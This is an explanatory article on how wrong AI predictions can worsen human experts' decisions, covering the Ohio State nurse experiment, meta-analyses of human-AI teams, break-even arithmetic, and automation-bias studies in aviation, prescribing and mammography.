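# How wrong AI predictions can make human experts decide worse

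## When advice counts as making an expert worse

A decision support system is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to the person who makes the final decision. Hospitals use them to rank patients by risk and to mark suspicious spots on scans, airports use them to screen luggage, and control rooms use them to sort alarms. This person usually has training for the work and could settle most cases without the software. When the software is wrong, some experts notice and correct it, but others make a worse decision than they would have made without it. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to measure how often this happens and to explain why.

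*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a hypothetical nurse working the night shift in an understaffed surgical ward. Alarms go off all night, most of them false. A dashboard rates the patients' vital signs second by second. It shows "low risk" for one patient, so the nurse moves on to the others. Minutes later, that patient's oxygen level plunges. The patient's heart rate had been creeping up for hours, and the algorithm had missed it.

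If the same nurse, using only the chart, would have seen the trend and stayed at the bedside, the tag turned a competent judgement into a mistake. If the nurse would have walked on anyway, the tag was wrong but did no harm. We can't tell which is true, because the story doesn't show what the nurse would have done without the dashboard.

### Outputs and terms

These systems can output a score, such as a 20 per cent risk of collapse within a day, or a category, such as "low risk". They can also flag a place or a moment, for example with a box on an X-ray or an alarm. Chatbots return text, which may be a diagnosis with reasons.

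Whether advice is wrong depends on the form it takes. A category is wrong when the patient belongs in another one. A flag can be wrong by appearing or by failing to appear, and people easily forget that a missing flag is advice too. Text can be partly wrong, as when it names the right disease but the wrong dose. Scores are harder to judge, because one in five patients with a true risk of 20 per cent does collapse, so a single collapse does not show that the score was wrong. An experimenter can still call a low score misleading for a patient who went on to collapse. *Wrong advice* here likewise means a prediction, flag or recommendation that is incorrect for the case at hand, whatever the system's average accuracy.

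The *unaided baseline* is how well the same or comparable experts do on the same cases without the AI. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when a nurse acts on a "low risk" prediction while the patient's chart shows a climbing heart rate. A nurse who misses the deterioration because no alarm sounded makes an *omission error*. Psychologists attribute both to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself.

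*Over-reliance*, a stricter charge, means following advice when the information available to the expert gave good reason to reject it. A nurse who had no chart or other sign to go on did not over-rely by following the advice, even if the outcome was bad. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine or because the machine has erred before.

The *weight of advice* measures how far an expert moves from her first estimate toward the advice. If the nurse rates her concern at 7 out of 10, sees a system rating of 2, and settles on 4.5, she has moved 2.5 of the 5 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. *Anchoring* is the pull of a value seen earlier on a later estimate. It can affect a nurse who saw the 2 before forming her own view, but the weight of advice can't then be measured because she has no first estimate. In a *negative consultation*,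 an expert changes a correct first judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Researchers can observe this directly only in a *decide-first workflow*, where the expert records a judgement before the AI's output appears.

### Three comparisons

To show that wrong advice made experts worse, a study must compare decisions made with that advice to the decisions experts make on the same cases without the system. The nurse experiment reported in AI Frontiers, for example, included a condition with no AI.

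Many well-known studies, including the mammography experiment of Dratsch and colleagues and the trial of Qazi and colleagues with flawed chatbot advice, compare how experts do under wrong advice with how they do under correct advice, rather than with how they do alone. The gap measures how strongly the advice influences them. Suppose experts are right in 90 per cent of cases under correct advice and in 45 per cent under wrong advice. If they would have been right in 80 per cent of the wrong-advice cases alone, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 35 percentage points. If those cases were so hard that they would have been right in only 45 per cent alone, it did not lower their accuracy at all. A large gap means that wrong advice probably did harm, since few trained people fail more than half of their ordinary cases, but it does not show how much.

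Another comparison is between the expert with AI and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. People with the AI were therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists similar shortfalls in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching. "Worse" in that title means worse than the AI alone. Such a shortfall is serious for a hospital deciding whether a doctor should review every scan, but it doesn't show whether the AI made the doctor's own judgement worse.

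One dataset allows all of these comparisons at once. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, tabulated seven clinical studies with a decide-first workflow, and counted for each judgement whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's output and the final answer were right. In the largest, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions with a real AI tool. Their counts give these percentages:

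| AI output | Judgements | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,715 | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| Wrong | 2,865 | 52.1% | 41.8% |
| All | 10,580 | 76.9% | 80.2% |

Wrong advice lowered the endoscopists' accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with their own first answers. The gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice was about 53 points, five times as large, mainly because the clips the AI got wrong were also hard for the doctors. Looking only at the last column would therefore lead readers to badly overestimate the harm. Overall, doctors with AI advice were more accurate than either the doctors alone or the AI alone, which was right 72.9 per cent of the time.

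In 1,494 cases, an endoscopist had the right answer and then received wrong advice, and in 540 of them (36 per cent) the endoscopist abandoned the right answer. Across the other six studies, the share of negative consultations ranged from 9 to 22 per cent. In all seven studies, however, the final answers were more accurate on average than the first ones.

First answers are not a perfect baseline, because people sometimes change their minds when they look twice. On 245 occasions, the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's were both wrong but the final answer was right, and on 173 both were right but the final answer was wrong. The AI's output can hardly explain those changes directly. To subtract the effect of a second look, a study needs a group that looks twice without AI. Other baselines also have weaknesses. Experts who return to the same cases weeks later may remember them, and a separate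 unaided group may be better or worse than the aided one.

### The break-even point

Whether a system helps on average depends on how often it is right and on what people do with it in either case. Call unaided accuracy U, accuracy under correct advice R, and accuracy under wrong advice W. If the system is correct in a share p of cases, average accuracy with the system is

pR + (1 − p)W.

This exceeds U only if

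p > (U − W) / (R − W).

With U = 0.80, R = 0.90 and W = 0.45, the threshold is 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. A system that is right in 95 per cent of cases raises the expert's average accuracy from 80 to 87.75 per cent, while one that is right in 70 per cent lowers it to 76.5 per cent. The expert would do better without the second system, even though it is usually right.

R and W depend on the user as much as on the software. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked through an example with the expert systems of the 1980s in mind. The aid is right 70 per cent of the time and the user, alone, 60 per cent. The user accepts half of the advice but cannot tell good advice from bad. That leaves less time for the cases where the user rejects the advice, and accuracy on those drops to 40 per cent. In the notation above, R is 0.5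 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 and W is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the threshold is 0.80. The aid's accuracy is below that, and the user's accuracy falls from 60 per cent to 55.

If the user accepts 70 per cent of the correct advice and only 30 per cent of the wrong advice, the threshold falls to about 0.59 and accuracy rises to 66 per cent with the same aid. Lehner and colleagues concluded that a user without some ability to tell good advice from bad would do better to routinely accept the advice or routinely ignore it. Weighing the advice also takes time and attention.

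In practice, the break-even threshold can be well below 0.78. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and the risk of rearrest. The AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. Subtracting the differences they report shows that people with advice did about 5.5 points better than unaided people when the AI was right, and about 5.3 points worse when it was wrong. The average gain was therefore roughly 3 points, and if those per-case effects held steady, an AI right about half the time would break even. The threshold is this low mainly because people tended to keep their own answers. They did so 80 per cent of the time when they disagreed with wrong advice, but they also adopted correct advice that contradicted them in only 34 per cent of cases. Many participants were laypeople,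 though, and an average across such different tasks is a poor guide to any one hospital ward.

### What an average gain can hide

The formula treats all errors as equal. In the example with p = 0.95, a thousand cases contain 950 with correct advice, which yield 95 additional right answers, and 50 with wrong advice, which yield 17.5 additional mistakes. If the 95 mostly prevent needless check-ups and the 17.5 are missed emergencies, comparing the totals means little. Once each added mistake does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as each added right answer does good, the system does net harm, even though accuracy still rises by 7.75 points. If the ratio is ten to one, the system has to be right in over 97 per cent of cases to avoid net harm.

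The harm from wrong advice also depends on which cases receive it, because U is an average over easy and hard cases. With the other numbers unchanged, if the 5 per cent of cases with wrong advice are easy ones, which experts alone get right 98 per cent of the time, a W of 0.45 means that wrong advice lowers accuracy on those cases by 53 percentage points. If they are hard ones, which experts alone get right half the time, it lowers accuracy by 5 points. Overall accuracy, aided and unaided, can be identical in the two situations, but in the first, patients with plain symptoms are harmed because wrong advice led experts to miss what any competent nurse would have seen.

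*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids whose errors resembled human errors with aids that erred where people usually do not. On questions that most people had answered correctly, the dissimilar aid led some of them to abandon their right answers, while the human-like aid helped many of those who had answered wrongly to correct themselves. According to AI Frontiers, the nurse experiment had the same pattern, with an algorithm that struggled on cases the nurses handled easily. Pairing an expert with a machine that has different weaknesses can therefore help on hard cases, but the machine's mistakes will fall on cases the expert would probably have got right alone.

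Averages also hide differences between people. At the *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their reading of chest X-rays on average, and uncertain AI predictions made it worse. He warned that giving the tool to everyone could help some physicians and harm others.

### The pooled evidence

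The best-known synthesis is the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. Effects are measured with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

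People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

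Neither pooled figure isolates the cases where the advice was wrong. People with AI can do better on average than people alone (g = 0.64) and still do worse on those cases, as happened with the endoscopists, whose average also rose. The negative figure compares people using AI with the better of the two performers alone, often the AI. It therefore doesn't prove that AI makes people worse, though readers sometimes cite it as proof.

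There are reasons to be cautious about even the general picture. The experiments tested doctors, students and paid online workers, and their results varied enormously. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) recoded all 74 papers and found that only 10 gave participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. A nurse who has worked with one dashboard for two years may do better or worse than these participants.

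A successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), appeared as a preprint in October 2026. It covered only generative AI and used AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), but only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments allowed that comparison, and the gap shrank to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that the 0.53 is too high. People checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. The review excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so its results apply far more to chatbot advice than to risk scores like the one on the nurse's dashboard.

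The evidence on clinicians points the same way but is thinner. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 health care studies and, according to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies of chatbots and other language models, only two of which allowed a pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy with and without the model. The ratio was 1.59 in favour of using the model, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or harmed accuracy.

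## An experiment with nurses and misleading predictions

The pooled results for clinicians mix cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) separated the two in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They measured how well nurses judged patients without AI, then how much good predictions improved those judgements and misleading ones worsened them. All three researchers come from Ohio State University and specialise in cognitive systems engineering, which treats people and their machines as one unit.

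### Ten patients on a screen

The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's press release *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the students as mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, who enrolled through a course activity. Each participant took the role of a nurse monitoring patients remotely, reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, and rated how concerned they were about each patient.

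For every case, the screen displayed the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results in a form meant to help the nurse see whether the patient was changing or stable. In the first of four conditions, participants saw only this information. The second added a solid red bar showing the algorithm's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care. The third instead added the algorithm's annotations on the data it treated as relevant to the patient's condition, and the fourth included both the percentage and the annotations. The researchers built these tools and modelled them on applications that hospitals already use.

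Participants without AI had the same patient data as those who saw a prediction. If only the participants without AI judged a patient correctly, missing information can't explain the difference. Those who saw a prediction made commission errors, because they went against evidence on their screens. But participants rated each patient only once, with any prediction already in view, so the experiment can't count negative consultations.

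### What "120 per cent worse" means

The concern scale runs from 0 to 10 in the press release and from 1 to 10 in the three researchers' article for AI Frontiers. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the outcome depends on differences between ratings. Nurses perform well when they give high ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and low ratings to those who did not. A nurse who gives every patient an 8 is right to worry about the emergencies but has not distinguished them from the other cases.

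The results chart in AI Frontiers expresses the effect of AI as the change in nurses' concern relative to how well they distinguished the two kinds of patient without AI. The calculation starts with the average concern for emergency patients minus the average concern for the others, both rated without AI. This is the unaided gap. The next step is to take the same difference for ratings made with AI, subtract the unaided gap from it, and divide the result by the unaided gap. With invented ratings, it works like this:

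| Condition | Emergency patients | Other patients | Gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | – |
| Good prediction | 8.2 | 1.8 | 6.4 | +60% |
| Misleading prediction | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | −100% |
| More misleading prediction | 4.6 | 5.4 | −0.8 | −120% |

At a loss of 96 per cent, the nurses can barely tell patients who are in danger from those who are safe. At 100 per cent, they no longer distinguish the two groups, and beyond that, as with a loss of 120 per cent, they worry more about the safe patients than about those in danger.

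The chart's wording would also fit a slightly different calculation, which divides the change in concern for one kind of patient by the unaided gap. A loss above 100 per cent would still mean a reversal. With the ratings in the table, 120 per cent of the gap is 4.8 points. Losing that much would lower an emergency patient's rating from 7 to 2.2, below the 3 that a nurse without AI gives a stable patient.

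Neither calculation measures how often the nurses made mistakes, so "120 per cent worse" does not mean that they made more than twice as many errors. Nor can the figure be compared with the endoscopists' loss of 10 percentage points in accuracy. The percentage also depends on how well the nurses did alone. If misleading advice narrows the gap by 3 points, a group that started with a gap of 2.5 points has lost 120 per cent of it, while a group that started with a gap of 5 has lost 60 per cent and still ranks the patients correctly.

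### Results at the two extremes

AI Frontiers reports that nurses did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. The university's release rounds these figures to a gain of 50 to 60 per cent and a loss of over 100 per cent. The loss is considerably larger than the gain in both. AI Frontiers also reports that nurses given misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, which fits the reading of the scale given above.

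Annotations made little difference when the percentage was also on the screen. Without the percentage, they had a similar but weaker effect. Morey and colleagues report that all three versions of the tool, including the one with annotations alone, improved performance when the algorithm was most correct and worsened it when the algorithm was most misleading. The combined version's result surprised the researchers. According to Ohio State University, performance collapsed even when a wrong prediction appeared next to explanatory data that did not support it. Rayo said that the red bar "swept everything else away". Other experiments have found that explanations often fail to expose an error.

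Design guidance from the same laboratory suggests one reason. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend plain numbers and icons for simple situations with little uncertainty, and graphs of continuous data for complex and uncertain ones. They also advise designers to put each value in context. For example, a marathon runner's resting heart rate can set off a hospital alarm all day even though nothing is wrong. When it is uncertain whether a patient is deteriorating, a single percentage leaves out most of what a nurse would need to question the prediction. The guidance is based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, which makes this explanation plausible but does not test it.

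Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case. Some cases were easy for nurses working without AI but not for the algorithm. On those cases, misleading predictions took away the advantage the nurses had when they worked alone. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggested that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was right.

In AI Frontiers, the researchers go further and argue that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patient, and that the nurses neither slacked nor consciously handed it the decision. The ratings alone can't show whether they are right, since a participant who reinterprets a rising heart rate because the bar is low may well give the same number as one who copies the bar without looking at the heart rate. The harm to the patient is the same, but the remedies would differ, because a hospital can more easily tell staff to look at the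 chart than change how they interpret it.

### Joint Activity Testing

The experiment also demonstrated Joint Activity Testing, a method that Morey, Rayo and their laboratory have developed since 2020 to evaluate people and a machine together as difficulty increases. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo trace the method to a 2020 conference paper on how systems behave when events stretch them beyond what their designers planned for. They had applied it in four domains by October 2021, according to Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing*.

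An evaluator first chooses a measure of performance and a measure of challenge. The nurse study measured performance by how well nurses separated emergency from non-emergency patients, and challenge by how badly the algorithm did on each case. The evaluator then assembles cases that cover the whole range, from those on which the AI does well to those on which it is badly wrong, and has people work on them with and without the AI. Finally, the evaluator plots people's performance against the level of challenge, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls a Joint Performance Graph. If the line for people with AI starts above the line for people alone but drops sharply below it as the challenge increases, the combination is brittle.

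Morey and colleagues derive two minimum requirements from this. Evaluators should measure the performance of people and AI together, and they should examine a range of challenging cases that produce strong, mediocre and poor AI performance. Evaluations of hospital software often meet neither. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores for spotting patients who deteriorate, using records of 362,926 patient encounters. The best, a machine-learning model, reached an AUROC of 0.895, meaning it had an 89.5% chance of ranking a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above a randomly chosen patient who did not. A widely known score without AI reached 0.831. A hospital can use this comparison to choose between algorithms. But the best model still ranks about one such pair in ten incorrectly, and the comparison does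 not show whether a nurse who sees its output would correct those errors or adopt them.

Averaging the nurses' results can hide the harm from misleading predictions, which is why results should be reported separately. Suppose that nine in ten predictions are as good as the best in the experiment and one in ten is as misleading as the worst. Even with the smallest gain and the largest loss, the average gap in nurses' concern between emergency and other patients widens by about 36 per cent (0.9 × 53 − 0.1 × 120). A hospital that looked only at this average would buy the tool without learning that, for a tenth of its patients, nurses were less concerned about emergencies than about other cases. The break-even formula, applied to the same ranges, gives a threshold between 59 and 69 per cent of predictions correct. This is a rough guide, because real predictions also fall between the extremes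 and the formula weighs all errors equally.

Reporting results separately for correct and wrong advice also matters because people who resist wrong advice may not be the ones who benefit from correct advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared performance on trials with misleading AI to a baseline for the same trials. Performance fell from 51.2 to 34.0 per cent among non-experts judging art, and from 51.0 to 43.9 per cent among professionals on a dermatology task. The tasks differed as well as the participants, so the smaller drop in dermatology does not show that expertise protected the professionals. In the art task, however, participants who did better with misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). With a single average, someone who follows all the advice and someone who ignores all of it would get similar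 scores, although they would need different help.

In AI Frontiers, the researchers concede that testing this way takes considerable planning and expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm. People tire and their time costs money, so each can judge only a few cases. The 462 participants, with ten cases each, could supply at most 4,620 ratings, while Edelson and colleagues could run their scores on all 362,926 of their encounters. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) describes the same mismatch in defence, where most AI needs many test points but people can run only a small number of cases. Testing with people also tends to come late in development, when changes are hard to make. The Ohio State group is writing software to help prepare cases faster and a guide to simpler analyses, so that teams without much statistical training can test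 early prototypes.

Evaluators also have to know where the algorithm fails before they can choose cases to test those failures. They know this for historical patients, whose outcomes are on record, but the test set will lack any kind of failure that no one has seen yet. Morey and Rayo designed the method to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones, but that works only if new failures follow the trend of earlier ones. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) called related methods for testing how human-AI teams cope with the unexpected promising, and called for more research to develop and validate them. The nurse study therefore can't fully support the researchers' statement in AI Frontiers that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict real-world effects. Someone would need to use such a test to predict how staff will perform on a ward, then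 check the prediction there.

AI Frontiers also warns against simply patching each failure a test uncovers, since tests always miss some failures and a patch can introduce new ones. The researchers would prefer evaluations that help professionals notice and recover from failures. This matters for rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which call for human oversight and so rely on a person who can do this.

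### From the screen to the ward

Students made up 97 per cent of the participants, which probably inflates the measured loss. Someone who has seen few deteriorating patients has less experience to weigh against a red bar showing a confident prediction, and the same shift in points is a larger percentage when the unaided gap is small. The researchers' analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but twelve licensed nurses are too few to estimate firmly how working nurses would do. Participants in a course activity also know that no patient will suffer, and some will have tried less hard than they would on duty.

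The experiment had only ten patients, so one unusual case at the misleading end could push the result in either direction. The researchers cite their large number of participants as a reason for confidence (most of their earlier projects had 20 to 30), but adding participants makes the average rating of each patient more precise without adding patients. The choice of cases also matters, because some of the misleading predictions were for patients whom nurses judge easily, where their accuracy had the most room to fall. And because the researchers chose cases to cover the whole range of AI performance, the share of misleading predictions in the experiment can't be used to estimate their share in a hospital.

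Unlike the participants, a nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and short of breath, ask how he feels, or take his blood pressure again. For *The fifth vital sign?*, nurses on four hospital units with about 100 beds rated how worried they were about each patient at the start of a shift and updated the score when their worry changed. The study reports that their worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The experiment asked for a similar rating, but participants had no patient to examine and so lacked many of the signs that could have contradicted the algorithm. It therefore overstates the effect of misleading predictions on bedside work, though this matters much less for nurses who monitor patients remotely, which was the task in the experiment.

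Colleagues can reduce or increase the harm that follows an AI alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse with 14 years' experience, who was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, so a large volume of fluid could flood her lungs. He raised his concern, but the charge nurse insisted on following the alert. Hart refused, and a physician stepped in with a drug instead. The alert may well have been right about the sepsis, but the treatment that protocol called for was dangerous for this patient. Hart's examination and the physician protected her, while the charge nurse added to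 the pressure to comply. An experiment in which each person rates patients alone includes neither this protection nor this pressure, so it may overstate the harm on one ward and understate it on another.

Other features of the experiment probably make the harm look smaller than it would be at work. Participants assessed one patient at a time, whereas a nurse on an understaffed night shift has several at once and is interrupted by alarms, so she has less time to compare a prediction with the chart. Participants also saw both good and bad predictions within ten cases, which gave them some chance to become suspicious. Nurses whose tool has been right for months have little reason to check it when it fails.

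A nurse's concern rating also doesn't measure what happens to the patient. A nurse whose concern drops from 7 to 5 may still visit the patient, and if she doesn't, a later alarm may bring her back in time. How much a misleading prediction harms patients therefore depends on how often someone checks on them again. Early-warning tools can still do a lot of good overall. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports a year-long trial of CONCERN, which predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. Across more than 60,000 patients, it reduced the risk of death by over 35 per cent and shortened the average stay by more than half a day. This does not contradict the experiment's results, because CONCERN is a different tool and draws on nurses' own observations. The lower death rate also doesn't rule out that some patients fared worse because a low score reassured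 their nurse. To find them, the trial's researchers would have to identify patients whom the system wrongly rated as safe and compare their care with that of similar patients on wards without it.

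## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing what the system misses

Psychologists began measuring commission and omission errors in flight simulators in the 1990s. Pilots were good subjects because a simulator records everything they do, and they can usually catch a wrong message from one cockpit instrument by checking another.

### Pilots and students in simulators

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave professional crews a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised some crews to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit instruments contradicted it, and three-quarters of them did so. A quarter of the crews with a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points. Both percentages are rough because few crews took part, but the traditional-checklist group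 provides something close to an unaided baseline, which many later experiments lack.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later formally defined automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes their definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut).

In a 1998 experiment, 25 airline pilots flew simulated routes in a cockpit with digital displays. On several occasions the automation entered a wrong value, such as an incorrect altitude, and no alarm sounded. Each of these failures was visible on the displays, but the pilots missed about 55 per cent of them. At another point an engine fire message appeared while the other engine indicators stayed normal. Pilots shut the engine down, and some later remembered further signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Crews interviewed after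 a real incident may therefore describe evidence that did not exist.

Reports of the pilots' commission errors conflict. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis that reviewed 74 studies from aviation, health care and other fields, lists a 1997 study by Mosier's group with the same 55 per cent omission rate but no commission errors. The omission rate is therefore the safer figure to cite.

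All 25 pilots had the automation, so the experiment can't show how many of the failures they would have caught without it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison with students and a simplified flight task. The students tracked a target on a screen while they watched several gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed a response. The students knew that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. On events that the aid missed, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time and students without it 97 per cent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the correct gauge was in plain view.

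The 38-point loss on missed events is large because the events were easy to catch. Almost every unaided student caught them, so the aid caused nearly all the omissions in the aided group. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than pilots and far less training, but the pilots' 55 per cent suggests that licensed professionals are vulnerable too.

*Check the box!*, a paper on automated selection of job candidates, describes a later flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. Two people who see the same wrong message can both accept it without checking, instead of correcting each other.

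Much professional advice is not simply right or wrong, and no gauge can check it the way one can check an engine fire alarm. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) studied 30 airline pilots who had to reroute a flight around bad weather. The researchers built three versions of a planning tool. In the simplest, pilots sketched their own routes on a map and the software calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. The second version let pilots set limits, such as a limit on turbulence, and then searched for a route that met them. The most automated version also proposed a route automatically.

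Some of the software's proposals were poor because it worked with an incomplete picture of the situation. For example, it could not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who received such a proposal were more likely to accept a poor plan than pilots who had to develop their own. The pilots thought aloud as they worked, and the recordings suggest that an early proposal influenced how they saw the whole situation and made them stop looking for alternatives sooner. No gauge could have shown them that the plan was poor, so they had to think of a better one, which the tool had seemed to make unnecessary.

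### Where attention goes

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) proposed a common explanation for these results. Researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately from *complacency*, which is insufficient monitoring of an automated system by the person supposed to supervise it. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that both arise when people give less attention to the underlying information than they would without the system.

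Complacency and automation bias can both occur in the same hospital ward. Suppose a bedside monitor has worked without fault for months. One night its alarm fails, and the nurse, busy with four other patients, does not look at the screen for an hour. She hasn't followed any bad advice, but she has become complacent and stopped checking whether the monitor works. On another night, she has the patient's chart open, reads "low risk" on the dashboard, and cancels her call to the doctor despite a climbing heart rate. This is automation bias, because she is actively making a decision and follows the dashboard over the other evidence. Either can lead to omission errors, since a nurse may miss an unflagged patient because she never looked or because she assumed the missing flag meant the patient was fine.

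People mostly become complacent when they have to divide their attention between tasks. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors: a system that has generally been reliable, several tasks at once, and the end of a shift. Each time a nurse skips a check and nothing goes wrong, she has a little more reason to skip the next one. She will keep doing this unless she notices a failure, which becomes less likely as she checks less.

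Reliability therefore has a drawback that the break-even formula leaves out, because the formula holds accuracy under wrong advice fixed. In the earlier example, a system that was right 95 per cent of the time raised experts' average accuracy to 87.75 per cent, although they were right in only 45 per cent of the cases where its advice was wrong. If its reliability made them so trusting that this share fell to 25 per cent, their average accuracy would drop by only one percentage point, to 86.75 per cent, and the hospital would hardly notice. But for a patient who received a wrong prediction, the chance of a wrong decision would rise from 55 to 75 per cent.

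People also follow wrong advice when they have a single task and enough time, which complacency in a busy cockpit does not explain. Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, which compared research from human factors and health care, pointed to how hard the advice is to check. Someone watching gauges can verify an alert at a glance if she has a moment to look. A doctor verifying a diagnosis has to go through the history, the test results and perhaps a reference book, so accepting it saves her considerable effort even when she has time.

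*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment that Lyell and colleagues published in 2017, tested this in medicine. In it, 120 medical students near the end of their degree prescribed drugs on a simulated hospital system. Depending on the scenario, the system gave no alerts, gave correct alerts, missed a real prescribing error, or warned of one that did not exist. When the system missed errors, the share that students overlooked was 25 to 33 percentage points higher than when it gave no alerts. Students acted on false alerts in 52 to 66 per cent of cases. Interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference to either kind of mistake, which is evidence against overload as the main cause.

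The students were also less likely to open the relevant drug references when the alerts were wrong than when there were no alerts, and those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. This fits the attention account. But some students opened the reference that would have exposed the error and still got it wrong, which Lyell and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Parasuraman and Manzey's account also covers these cases, since a person can look at a page without taking it in.

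A theory that explains both why people don't look and why they look without effect is hard to refute unless someone measures where they look. Another possible explanation is that a student reads the reference carefully, understands it, and decides that the system is probably right anyway. The nurses' ratings in Ohio State's experiment could also be explained either way.

### Cancers the computer left unmarked

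Researchers could study a real medical system with frequent, documented errors in mammography. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks possible abnormalities on a breast X-ray. The marks are meant to direct a reader's attention, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In early evaluations, the R2 ImageChecker, a widely used CAD tool, marked around 90 per cent of cancers, but it also made about two marks per case, so readers spent much of their time dismissing false ones.

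In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happens when CAD misses a cancer. They first asked 20 British film readers, who had already taken part in a larger trial of the tool, to read 60 cases with it. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of them, compared with roughly a third in the earlier trial. It had either left the images unmarked or marked only the wrong area. To keep the readers from noticing the change, the researchers matched the new set to the old ones in size, number of correctly marked cancers and frequency of false marks.

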